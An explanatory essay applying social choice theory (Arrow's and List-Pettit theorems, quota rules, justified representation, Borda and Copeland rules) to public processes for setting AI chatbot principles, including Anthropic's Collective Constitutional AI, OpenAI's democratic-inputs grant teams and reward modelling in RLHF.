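Judgment aggregation, the theory of yes-or-no verdicts on several propositions, fits the Polis ballot better than Arrow's framework does. Its central problem appears when the propositions have logical connections. Suppose the teacher, the nurse and the driver vote on what a chatbot should do:

| | Give medical advice | Give legal advice | Give both |
|---|---|---|---|
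| Teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Driver | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but a majority wants medical advice, a majority wants legal advice, and a majority does not want both. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives an example in which a majority denies that a country has weapons of mass destruction, a majority holds that an action is right if and only if the country has them, and a majority still supports the action.

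Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. For connected propositions like those in the table, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of consistent individual verdicts;
- always return a consistent verdict on every proposition;
- give each person the same weight;
- decide each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, by the same formula each time.

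The theorem resembles Arrow's, with propositions in place of pairs of options. It does not require rankings, so the format of the Polis ballot does not prevent the theorem from applying.

Collective Constitutional AI avoids the theorem for other reasons. Most of its statements are logically independent, as a chatbot can be respectful without being honest, or honest without being respectful. A chatbot's constitution also doesn't have to settle every question, whereas a court or legislature often has to decide one way or the other. The statements on the common good and individual liberty both failed, and leaving out the first did not commit the constitution to the second.

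A higher threshold also helps. Dietrich and List study quota rules, which accept a proposition if its supporters exceed a set number, and work out which quotas guarantee consistent results. Suppose three propositions can't all be true, and each needs more than two-thirds support to pass. If all three passed, fewer than a third of the voters would have rejected each one. Those groups together couldn't include every voter, so at least one voter would have accepted all three, which is a contradiction. If every voter is consistent, then, the three can't all pass. The same argument works for k propositions that can't all be true, if each needs more than (k − 1)/k support.

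Such guarantees cover logical contradictions, which are rare among principles for chatbots. More often, two principles are compatible in general but conflict over a particular request, as with the scary story. No quota can determine which principle should prevail in that case.

### A constitution that nobody accepts in full

Even when the principles are perfectly compatible, a vote on each one can produce a list that no voter would have chosen. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, imagine 13 people who vote yes or no on three propositions (in their first example the propositions are contests between Republicans and Democrats for three offices). The voters choose these combinations:

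| Combination | Votes |
|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 3 |
| Yes, yes, no | 1 |
| Yes, no, yes | 1 |
| Yes, no, no | 1 |
| No, yes, yes | 0 |
| No, yes, no | 3 |
| No, no, yes | 3 |
| No, no, no | 1 |

"No" wins on the first proposition by seven votes to six, and "yes" wins on the other two by the same margin. The result is "no, yes, yes", the only combination that nobody voted for.

This can happen in real elections. In 1990, Californians voted on 28 propositions at once. Brams and colleagues examined the ballots of 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, and *The paradox of multiple elections* reports that none of them was on the winning side on all 28.

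Condorcet's cycle is a special case. Suppose we ask the teacher, the nurse and the driver from the abortion example whether declining is better than a summary, whether a summary is better than an opinion, and whether an opinion is better than declining. Each of them answers yes to two of the questions, and each question gets a majority for yes. Together the three majority answers form a cycle, so nobody who ranks the three options could have given all of them.

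Brams and colleagues also show that majority voting on separate items selects the package that would win if each voter gave every package one point for each item that matched their vote and subtracted one for each item that did not. In effect, the count ranks packages on the voters' behalf, assuming that every item matters equally and that nobody's view of one item depends on what happens to another.

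GAC sets a much higher bar than a majority, but the paradox can still occur. The calculation below does not come from any of the works cited here. It assumes two opinion groups, the cut-off of 0.723, and a vote from every participant on every statement.

Seven principles can all pass even though every participant rejects one of them. This happens if each opinion group splits into seven equal parts, with the first part rejecting only the first principle, the second only the second, and so on. Six-sevenths of each group then accept any given principle, so each principle scores (6/7)² = 36/49, or about 0.735, which is enough to pass.

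With six principles this can't happen. If a principle passes, the shares of the two groups that accept it, a and b, have a product of at least 0.723. For a given product, a + b is smallest when a and b are equal, so a + b is at least 2√0.723, or about 1.7006. The shares that do not accept the principle, 1 − a and 1 − b, therefore add up to at most 0.2994, or at most 1.80 across six principles.

For nobody to accept all six, every person in both groups would have to refuse at least one. The refusals would then add up to at least 1 in each group, and so to at least 2 altogether. As 1.80 is less than 2, somebody accepts all six. In fact the refusals in one of the groups come to no more than 0.90, so at least a tenth of that group accepts the whole list. (Both results survive Polis's adjustment for small numbers of votes if each group has more than about a hundred members.)

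If 95% of people accepted each of the public constitution's 75 principles, and their views on each were independent of their views on the others, only about 2% would accept all 75. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the true figure may be higher. It can't be calculated from the votes, because the average participant voted on only about one statement in seven. With so many votes missing, even the guarantee for six principles no longer holds, since the people who accepted one principle may never have seen another.

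Everyone in the seven-principle example still gets six principles they accept, which many people would call a good compromise. Brams and colleagues make a similar point about their own paradox. The winning combination is nobody's first choice, but most voters might still prefer it to the most popular combination. The calculation does, however, count against describing the finished constitution as something the participants agreed to. Anthropic could easily have added a question asking them to accept or reject the finished list.

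### Representing people who vote on a few statements

GAC favours statements that nearly everyone accepts. A list meant to reflect the range of opinion would need a different rule. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne et al., 2022) gives the example of a public in which 51% of people agree with one set of comments and 49% with another. A list of the most popular comments contains only the first set. If Polis sorted the two camps into separate groups, GAC would not solve the problem, because every comment would score close to zero.

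*Justified representation* addresses this case. If n people vote and the list has room for k statements, a group of n/k people is large enough to claim one place. Whenever a group of at least that size all approve of the same statement, at least one member must approve of something on the list. With 1,000 people and ten places, this applies to any 100 people who share an approval, so the 49% could not end up with nothing. A stronger version guarantees more to larger groups with more in common. In the same example, if 300 people all approve of the same three statements, at least one of them must approve of three statements on the list.

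Whether this is a good aim depends on what the list is for. A government that wants to know what people think about ride-sharing should hear from both camps. But in a constitution for one chatbot, representing both sides of a dispute may give the model opposite instructions. The condition is also very easy to satisfy when some statements are almost unanimous, since they represent nearly everyone. Halpern and colleagues removed comments with more than 60% approval from their experiments for this reason. The public constitution consists of statements of that kind, so it probably satisfies the basic condition, but GAC does not guarantee it.

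A guarantee is much harder to achieve when participants don't vote on every comment. In the Taiwanese government's Polis discussion of ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 10.6 of them, or roughly 5%. Halpern and colleagues therefore asked how many people an organiser would need to consult if each voted on only a few comments.

Methods that fix in advance which comments to show to whom can fail even when the task is to choose a list of two. Suppose that half the participants approve only of comment 1, while the other half approve of comments 2 and 3. The list must include comment 1, because half the participants approve of nothing else. But all three comments have 50% approval, so the totals do not show which one the list must include. To find out, the organiser has to ask the same person about two of the three, and a schedule drawn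 up in advance may never put the right pair together when, for example, 275 comments form 37,675 pairs.

Longer lists can require the organiser to find the right set of three, four or more comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some list lengths, the number of people needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the number of comments multiplies the number of people needed by 2,048. A method that consults fewer people can have an arbitrarily small chance of success.

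An adaptive method, which uses earlier votes to decide what to show next, does far better. The method starts with an arbitrary list and shows each newcomer the whole list and some other comments. Each person gives a list one point for the first comment they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Because a person's later approvals earn less, a comment adds more to the score if the people who approve of it approve of little else on the list. The method keeps swapping comments in and out until no addition would raise the score by much. With high probability, the final list satisfies both justified representation and the stronger version, and the number of people needed grows only a little faster than the number of comments.

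That result describes growth, and the worst-case numbers are still impractically large. The formula gives about six billion participants for a list of five out of 275 comments, with 20 votes from each person and 95% confidence. If the organiser protects only groups of twice the normal size, it gives about 18 million.

The method does better on real discussions than in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues tested a refined version on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, using lists of five, seven and ten comments and 20 votes per person. In 83% of runs, the resulting list passed a test that is sufficient for the stronger guarantee. A list of the most popular comments, drawn up with access to every vote, failed the test in 38% of cases, though a list can fail it and still be representative. The researchers had to use a program to predict most of the missing votes before running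 the simulations, so the results depend partly on the accuracy of its predictions.

In votes from two opposed political forums on Reddit, about a quarter of the voters approved of at most one of the ten most popular comments. With full information, fewer than a tenth approved of at most one of the comments chosen by the proportional method.

A less demanding aim is to give as many people as possible at least one statement they approve of. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, to come close to the best result a practical algorithm can guarantee, the number of queries in a fixed schedule must grow with the square of the number of statements. With an adaptive method, the number of queries again needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of statements. The paper's algorithms also did well on real Polis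 data, including when some votes were wrong as well as missing.

Polis is also adaptive, but it uses earlier votes to show people more of the popular statements, not to look for unrepresented groups. Anthropic could not simply have switched to Halpern and colleagues' method, because its guarantee requires each person to vote on more statements than the final list will contain. The public constitution had 75 principles, and the average participant cast fewer than 40 votes.

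## What did OpenAI's ten grant teams ask people for?

Unlike Anthropic, which tested one process, OpenAI paid ten outside teams to invent their own. In May 2023 its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how to decide what rules AI systems should follow. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. Each winning team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 people and publish a report by October. OpenAI described the lessons in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) and announced a new team to continue the work, which led to the later consultation on the Model Spec.

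OpenAI, in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), had defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent method. That definition combines deliberation with voting and leaves out bargaining. OpenAI also said that the results would not bind it, at least for now, and that it cared less about the answers than about finding better ways to reach them.

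OpenAI (2023) also published the teams' code with a short description of each project. The teams collected very different things:

| Team | What it collected | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Values, and judgments about which value is wiser | A "moral graph" of values |
| Case Law for AI Policy | Experts' considerations about specific cases | A repository of cases to use as precedents |
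| Collective Dialogues | Written opinions, votes on them and a final vote | Three sets of policy guidelines |
| Deliberation at Scale | Statements and opinions from small video calls | Statements that participants agreed on |
| Recursive Public | Statements and Polis votes | Summaries of agreement and disagreement |
| Aligned (Energize.AI) | Live public input on guidelines | Guidelines with support across opposed groups |
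| Generative Social Choice | Opinions in free text | A short list of representative statements |
| Inclusive.AI | Voting tokens spread over statements | A comparison of voting methods |
| Rappler | Comments in focus groups | At least 95 policy ideas |
| Ubuntu-AI | African artists' designs and backgrounds | A platform that pays artists for their data |

### Votes on short statements

Several teams collected much the same material as Anthropic. Recursive Public, a project of the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, used the same tool, Polis. Its paper, *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), reports on 528 international volunteers, 327 members of a youth cohort and 212 people in Taiwan. When the team asked about priorities for governing AI, 307 of 389 statements got at least 70% agreement.

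The team then asked whether a chatbot's answers on subjects such as women's rights should vary with local law and culture. In the youth cohort, only two of 51 statements reached 70%. The team concludes that agreement on broad questions may not extend to narrower ones. But in Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements on the same subject reached 70%, so the result also depends on who votes and what statements they write.

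The team used Claude to sort statements on this question into themes. Statements in favour of universal principles drew 281 agreements and 86 disagreements, and those in favour of adapting to local context drew 255 and 104. The two positions are opposed, but each won more than 70% of the votes on its statements, and nobody had to choose between them. The totals cover 42 different statements, so they don't prove that a majority held both positions.

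Deliberation at Scale put people into small video calls with an AI facilitator. In Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?*, team member CeesJan Mol reports that 449 people took part in the last test. They gave 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, about 11 per statement, and the team was confident of agreement on 226 of the statements. Some participants left halfway through, and one was unsure whether the others could see their answers because nobody had responded.

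Rappler, a Philippine news site, held more than a dozen consultations, some moderated by a person and some by ChatGPT. Participants found the human-moderated ones more engaging and trustworthy.

*Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023) presents a platform for the global governance of advanced AI models. The platform uses an algorithm like the one behind Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that looks for notes that people who usually disagree find helpful. Group-aware consensus in Polis has a similar aim.

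### How Democratic Fine-Tuning built a moral graph

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team wanted to know which values participants thought wisest. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a criterion for choosing that is more than a means to an end. For example, if you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you need one that is open, but you value intimacy.

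The team recruited 500 Americans to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl wanted advice on whether to have an abortion. In another, a parent asked how to handle a ten-year-old who refused to do homework, and in the third, a user asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. It asked about their past choices and wrote a "values card" that listed what they paid attention to. Participants could ask for changes to the card.

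GPT-4 therefore helped write the ballots. One participant began by calling abortion murder and ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would be wrong for Muslims and Buddhists. When the chatbot asked again, the participant answered "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value. The published transcript shows no revised card with that limit. Still, 89.1% of participants said the process represented them well.

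After merging cards with the same meaning, the team used GPT-4 to write stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to rely on discipline realises that curiosity is a better way to foster a child's sense of achievement. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure".

The team drew an arrow from the first value to the second if most voters agreed, and labelled it with the context in which it held. According to the team's first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. It dropped two of the 71 arrows that had enough votes to consider. The final graph in the later paper has 85 values and 100 arrows. If all 500 people judged three stories,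 the arrows average at most 15 judgments each.

To find the winning values in each context, the team used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores well if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that also score well. Suppose one person thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A. D gains from both people's judgments, although the first person never considered D.

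Klingefjord and colleagues hope that this brings expertise to the top without anyone choosing the experts. They looked at "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with personal experience of considering an abortion expressed most often. As more judgments came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is a promising example more than a test, because it covers one value in one scenario, and the value appeared in only 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13.

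### Is "wiser than" a vote or a reason?

Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting because it averages values from different contexts and ignores what people learn. They reject bargaining because participants would need to tell one another which trade-offs they would accept, which is hard on a large scale. They compare their process to Wikipedia, where a large group works on a shared structure and ultimately approves it.

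The record shows something closer to a vote. Participants chose one of a few fixed answers to a question, and the team counted the answers and applied a rule. The question was unusual because participants judged whether a change from one value to another was a gain in wisdom, rather than which value they liked better. People can argue about such a claim, and the story contained an argument for it. Klingefjord and colleagues say they borrowed this idea from deliberative democracy.

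Participants thus voted on reasons but could not answer a story or offer a better argument. GPT-4 wrote the arguments, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One way to check would be to show half the participants a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally polished story about the reverse move. If majorities approved both, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling skill.

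### Can the judgments form a cycle?

They can, even if every participant is consistent. Suppose the teacher, the nurse and the driver judge three values for advising parents:

| | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Curiosity | Discipline | Family harmony |
| Nurse | Discipline | Family harmony | Curiosity |
| Driver | Family harmony | Curiosity | Discipline |

Two of the three think curiosity is wiser than discipline, two think discipline is wiser than harmony, and two think harmony is wiser than curiosity. This is Condorcet's cycle again, with "wiser than" in place of "better than".

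Dropping arrows that a substantial minority disputes makes cycles less likely. As with quota rules, requiring more than two-thirds support for each arrow rules out cycles of three values if everyone judges every pair consistently, but it doesn't rule out cycles of four. For example, if four equal groups rank the values ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then 75% of people think A is wiser than B, 75% B wiser than C, 75% C wiser than D, and 75% D wiser than A. In the study, different people judged different pairs, so even the guarantee for three values did not hold.

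Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle and ignored its arrows when they combined the results. Finding only one is weak reassurance, because the graph's 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. A graph with so few arrows is unlikely to contain many cycles, whatever people think.

The researchers expect cycles when a question is about power and one side must lose. They suggest then using separate models for different groups, or another method such as voting. But the three people in the example have different opinions about parenting, and their interests don't conflict. A majority vote on each pair would also reproduce the cycle.

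They also suggest that information about how values fit together might overcome the impasses of social choice theory, though they leave the full argument for later. Contexts do help, because two values need not compete if one suits a user in distress and the other suits a user who wants facts. But within a single context, the team still had to combine comparisons that might conflict. PageRank always produces a ranking, but it violates Arrow's independence condition by design, because the order of any two values depends on judgments about the others.

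### Case Law for AI Policy asked about particular cases

The Case Law team, mostly from the University of Washington, started from specific requests to a chatbot. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sold user data asked what its legal strategy should be.

In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, in groups of three or four. The experts considered five kinds of reply:

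- a warning that the request breaks the content policy;
- a refusal that refers the user to a professional;
- general advice without specific facts;
- a specific answer that cites facts;
- a follow-up question.

The experts said which replies were appropriate and explained what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended on where the company operated, whether children played, what data it collected, whether advertisers also collected data, and what its terms of service said. The experts commented on one another's considerations, so they exchanged reasons, but only within a small group of professionals.

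GPT-4 then wrote new cases by varying one consideration at a time. For example, the advertisers might collect no data, collect their own, or share it with the company. In the next step of the proposal, members of the public rate each of the five replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, possible harm to themselves and possible harm to others. They can also edit the cases. Feng and colleagues report no results for this step.

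These five replies are alternatives to one another, unlike most principles in a constitution. If participants ranked them and the team combined the rankings, Arrow's theorem would apply. Under the proposal, participants rate the replies instead, and there is no formula for turning conflicting ratings into one judgment.

The argument for asking about cases is that people may agree on what to do in a case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author later began working with the team, traces this idea to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, participants could have directly judged the request for a scary story that Anthropic's publicly trained model declined. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the method requires someone to decide beforehand who counts as an expert. Deciding cases separately can also produce conflicting precedents, much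 as separate votes on connected propositions can produce conflicting results.

### Collective Dialogues ended with a vote on the whole policy

The Collective Dialogues team went further than the other two in producing a finished text that the public could accept or reject. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs of the team's process with the US public, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. The team recruited 1,500 or 1,600 people for each run, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

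A run began with 250 to 300 people on Remesh, an online discussion platform. They learned about the issue, answered open-ended questions, and voted on other people's answers. In some votes they said whether they agreed with an answer, and in others they chose which of two they preferred. Nobody could read everything, so software predicted the missing votes.

Remesh used these votes to estimate each person's ranking of the answers, so Arrow's theorem might seem to apply. But it used the rankings only to choose a varied set of answers to display. To choose material for the policy, the team used agreement, with the score

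b_i = min(a_i1, a_i2, …, a_iN),

where a_ij is the share of group j that agrees with answer i. An answer that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans support scores at most 0.58. Unlike group-aware consensus, this score takes the lowest rate instead of a product, and Konya and colleagues defined the groups beforehand, by age, gender, religion, race and party. The score of one answer could still depend on votes about others, because the software used those votes to fill the gaps.

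GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses. It also estimated how strongly an answer supported each clause, and the team multiplied that estimate by the answer's agreement score. For example, if an answer's support for a clause was 0.8 and its agreement score was 0.6, the clause scored 0.48. The facilitators then used their own judgment to pick seven to 15 clauses, looking for variety and coherence as well as good support.

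Experts found through the facilitators' personal networks revised the draft. One doctor asked for a ranking of medical sources, and the team added a clause that put medical societies' guidelines first and doctors' opinions last. Another 250 to 300 members of the public then commented on the policy and gave reasons for and against it. Finally, 1,000 people read the policy and a selection of those reasons, then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

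| Support for the whole policy | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 85% | 87% |
| Independents | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Republicans | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Everyone | 75% | 81% | 78% |

Support was at least 72% in every party group, even on vaccines. Participants also voted on the finished policy, whereas nobody voted on the finished list in Collective Constitutional AI. Because participants could only support the policy or not, Arrow's theorem does not apply. But they also could not compare the policy with an alternative, which gave the facilitators who chose the clauses considerable influence over the outcome.

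The support figures may be somewhat high. In the final medical sample, 26% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Only 54% of the concerned participants supported the policy, compared with 87% of those who were more excited. Weighting participants' attitudes to match the Pew survey lowers overall support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues warn that true support could be as much as 10% lower.

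OpenAI adds that every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to ever restrict an assistant's answers. Majority voting produced results they strongly disliked. A score based on the least favourable demographic group does little for such people if they are spread across parties, ages and religions, since they may be a small minority in each. The final vote recorded them as opponents, along with anyone who mildly objected to the wording.

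### Views that changed from day to day

Many of the ten teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI's summary gives no figures, and part of the change could come from different people taking part on different days. But even small changes can matter when a rule has a cut-off. Under Anthropic's rule, a fall from 86% to 84% agreement in both opinion groups would have excluded a statement.

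Arrow's theorem allows for people changing their minds. A voting rule gives one result for Monday's rankings and another for Tuesday's, and the independence condition limits how the results may differ. But the theorem takes each day's rankings as given and doesn't determine which day's should count.

How an organiser should treat changed ballots depends on why people changed them. If people answered almost at random because they had never thought about the question, their ballots are poor measurements, and the organiser should ask more people or ask again. If they changed their minds because they heard a good argument, the later ballots should count for more than the earlier ones, and averaging the two would discard what people had learned.

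The process can also change the answers. In the last stage of Collective Dialogues, Konya and colleagues asked participants whether they supported a policy before they voted on its individual clauses, and again afterwards. Support rose every time they ran this comparison. Perhaps people understood the policy better, or wanted to be consistent after approving most of its parts. Either way, organisers have some influence over the result when they choose when to take the vote.

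OpenAI concludes that a process should look for values that are hard to change, but also be repeated often enough to detect changes in opinion. Participants in Collective Dialogues also favoured regular revision. All three policies included a clause calling for updates as new issues arose and AI improved, and on average 85% of voters supported it.

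## Does Arrow's theorem apply when people rank chatbot answers?

OpenAI's next large consultation asked people for rankings, the kind of ballot that Arrow's theorem is about. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person read between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where the best reply may be a matter of opinion. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and rated some criteria for a good answer. They did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's long description of how its models should behave.

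One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. One answer covered environmental, medical, ethical and cultural considerations and left the decision to the user. Another treated diet as a matter of personal freedom, another defended beef as part of many food cultures, and the last said people should definitely stop because cows suffer. These answers are mutually exclusive, as Arrow's theorem requires, because the chatbot can give only one as its reply.

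### Comparing people with a document

OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, use the Model Spec to rank the same answers, and called this set-up the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

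If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random guessing would score about 50%, so 80% is well above chance. But part of the agreement may come from the model rather than the Spec. The Spec leaves a lot open, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

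Arrow's theorem has no bearing on this comparison, because nobody has to work out what the group prefers. The teacher, the nurse and the driver have preferences about abortion questions that form a majority cycle, but a document's ranking can still be compared with each person's. If the document ranks declining first, the summary second and an opinion last, as the teacher does, it agrees with the teacher on all three pairs of options and with the nurse and the driver on one pair each. The total is five pairs out of nine, or 56%.

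OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model used the disagreements between participants and the ranker, along with the participants' explanations, to propose new wording. The ranker then applied the new wording, and proposals were kept if they raised its agreement with the participants' rankings. OpenAI ran one version on large batches of conversations and another on single conversations, and both produced similar proposals.

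On the other route, a researcher read the responses as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified participants' written explanations as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the intention behind each change. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated route missed this preference. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger crowd.

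The researcher followed no fixed rule for turning ballots into proposals, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to that step. The automated route is closer to a vote, because choosing the text that best matches people's rankings means choosing a ranking for them. If the Spec could be worded to produce any ranking, and agreement is counted in pairs, the best text would give the ranking that matches the most individual pairwise judgments. Voting theorists call this Kemeny's rule. It respects unanimity and has no dictator, but it violates independence. For the teacher, the nurse and the driver, it produces a three-way tie, since a document that copied any one of their rankings would score 56%. So the theorem applies once someone uses the comparison to pick a winner. In OpenAI's case, staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt, so the count alone did not determine the result.

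### Averaging positions

A later analysis of the same study did merge the rankings. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, tested whether scores based on the participants' criteria could predict which answers people preferred. As one benchmark, they made a single crowd ranking for each prompt by averaging each answer's position across people's rankings and ordering the answers by those averages. This is the Borda count in another form, because a better average position means more points.

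Arrow's theorem applies here. The step takes individual rankings of three or more rival answers and returns a collective ranking, so it must break at least one of Arrow's conditions. The Borda count breaks independence, as in this small example:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | A | B | C |
| Two people | B | C | A |

A's average position is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 1.8, and B's is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 1.6, so B comes first. But if the organisers remove C, A beats B by three votes to two. A also wins if C stays on the list and the two people in the bottom row move it to last place, because A's average improves to 1.4, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

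OpenAI's participants came close to producing such a case. Fourteen people ranked the answers about beef by their own preferences. Seven preferred the balanced answer to the one about personal freedom, six preferred the reverse, and one ranked them equally. If tied answers share the average of their positions, the balanced answer comes first with an average position of 1.68, against 1.75 for the personal-freedom answer. But one of the seven had ranked the personal-freedom answer last. If that person had ranked it second, still behind the balanced answer, the personal-freedom answer's average would have improved to 1.61 and it would have come first, even though the balanced answer would still have won the direct comparison by seven to six.

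This mattered little for Hitzig and colleagues, because they used the merged ranking to check a method, not to set a rule for ChatGPT. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. One answer was the crowd's earlier favourite, and the other two were rewritten versions of it. The scores predicted individual preferences a little over 60% of the time, but they matched the crowd ranking on about 75% of pairs. When people are divided over two answers, a score can't agree with all of them, but it can agree with their average, so a good match with the crowd ranking can hide a lot of disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues say that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences.

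### Does the theorem rule out democratic training?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws a much broader conclusion from Arrow's theorem. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on people's judgments. People compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The chatbot is then trained further to favour answers with high scores.

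Mishra assumes that the people who judge the answers are representative of all users, and asks whether a voting rule could combine their preferences democratically. No rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, so Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process, and recommends that developers publish the rule they use.

The recommendation is sound, as Mishra's example shows. Of 100 people, 30 rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3; another 45 rank them 2, 3, 1; and the other 25 rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 wins if only first-place votes are counted, but answer 1 wins under instant runoff. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) Two developers with the same feedback could therefore train different chatbots if they used different voting rules.

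Arrow's theorem would rule out democratic training only if a democratic rule had to satisfy independence, and most voting theorists think it need not. Without that requirement, there are several acceptable rules to choose from. Conitzer and colleagues mention Mishra's paper but take a more practical view. They propose that a jury rank the possible answers to each prompt, and that an explicit voting rule merge these rankings before the reward model learns from them. In the basic version of RLHF that they describe, one evaluator ranks each set of answers, so nobody decides how to settle disagreements between evaluators.

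Mishra's other argument uses Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights. Sen showed that no rule can accept all possible preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people each the final say over a private choice. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each has the final say over his own reading, nobody reading the book beats Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so every outcome loses to another.

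Mishra's version for chatbots does not work. In the example, two people rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that it is complicated. One ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting private preferences puts "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist", and that this conflicts with unanimity. But that order is consistent with unanimity, because the only preference the two people share is for "complicated" over "fascist".

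Sen's theorem is still correct, but it applies only when some choices are private. A chatbot's answer about a party isn't private to anyone if every user gets the same answer, though an answer given to one user might be. Letting users adjust their own chatbots would settle much of what is private. Sen's conflict would then arise only if people also cared about what other people's chatbots say, as Prude cares about what Lewd reads. Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users, which one can support without Sen's theorem, simply because people want different things.

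### The vote inside preference training

Developers who use RLHF already apply a voting rule, even if they didn't choose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count.

The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). The method assumes that a person prefers y to another answer z with probability

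1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

When the scores are equal, y has a 50% chance of winning, and that chance approaches 100% as y's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's recorded choices as well as possible. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals the share of its comparisons that it won. A higher score means a higher predicted chance, so the answers that won more often on average must have higher scores. The average share of wins is the Borda count on a different scale. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

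In the five-person example, A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 60% of comparisons with C, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

This undercuts Mishra's conclusion but strengthens the recommendation. In the idealised case, training produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but gives up independence to do so. So a usable rule exists and is already in use, but hardly anyone announces it. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training can follow the Borda rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. They regard results like Arrow's as suggestive for RLHF but not decisive.

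A step that looks like routine data cleaning can change the voting rule. Many developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins both of its contests and replaces B in first place.

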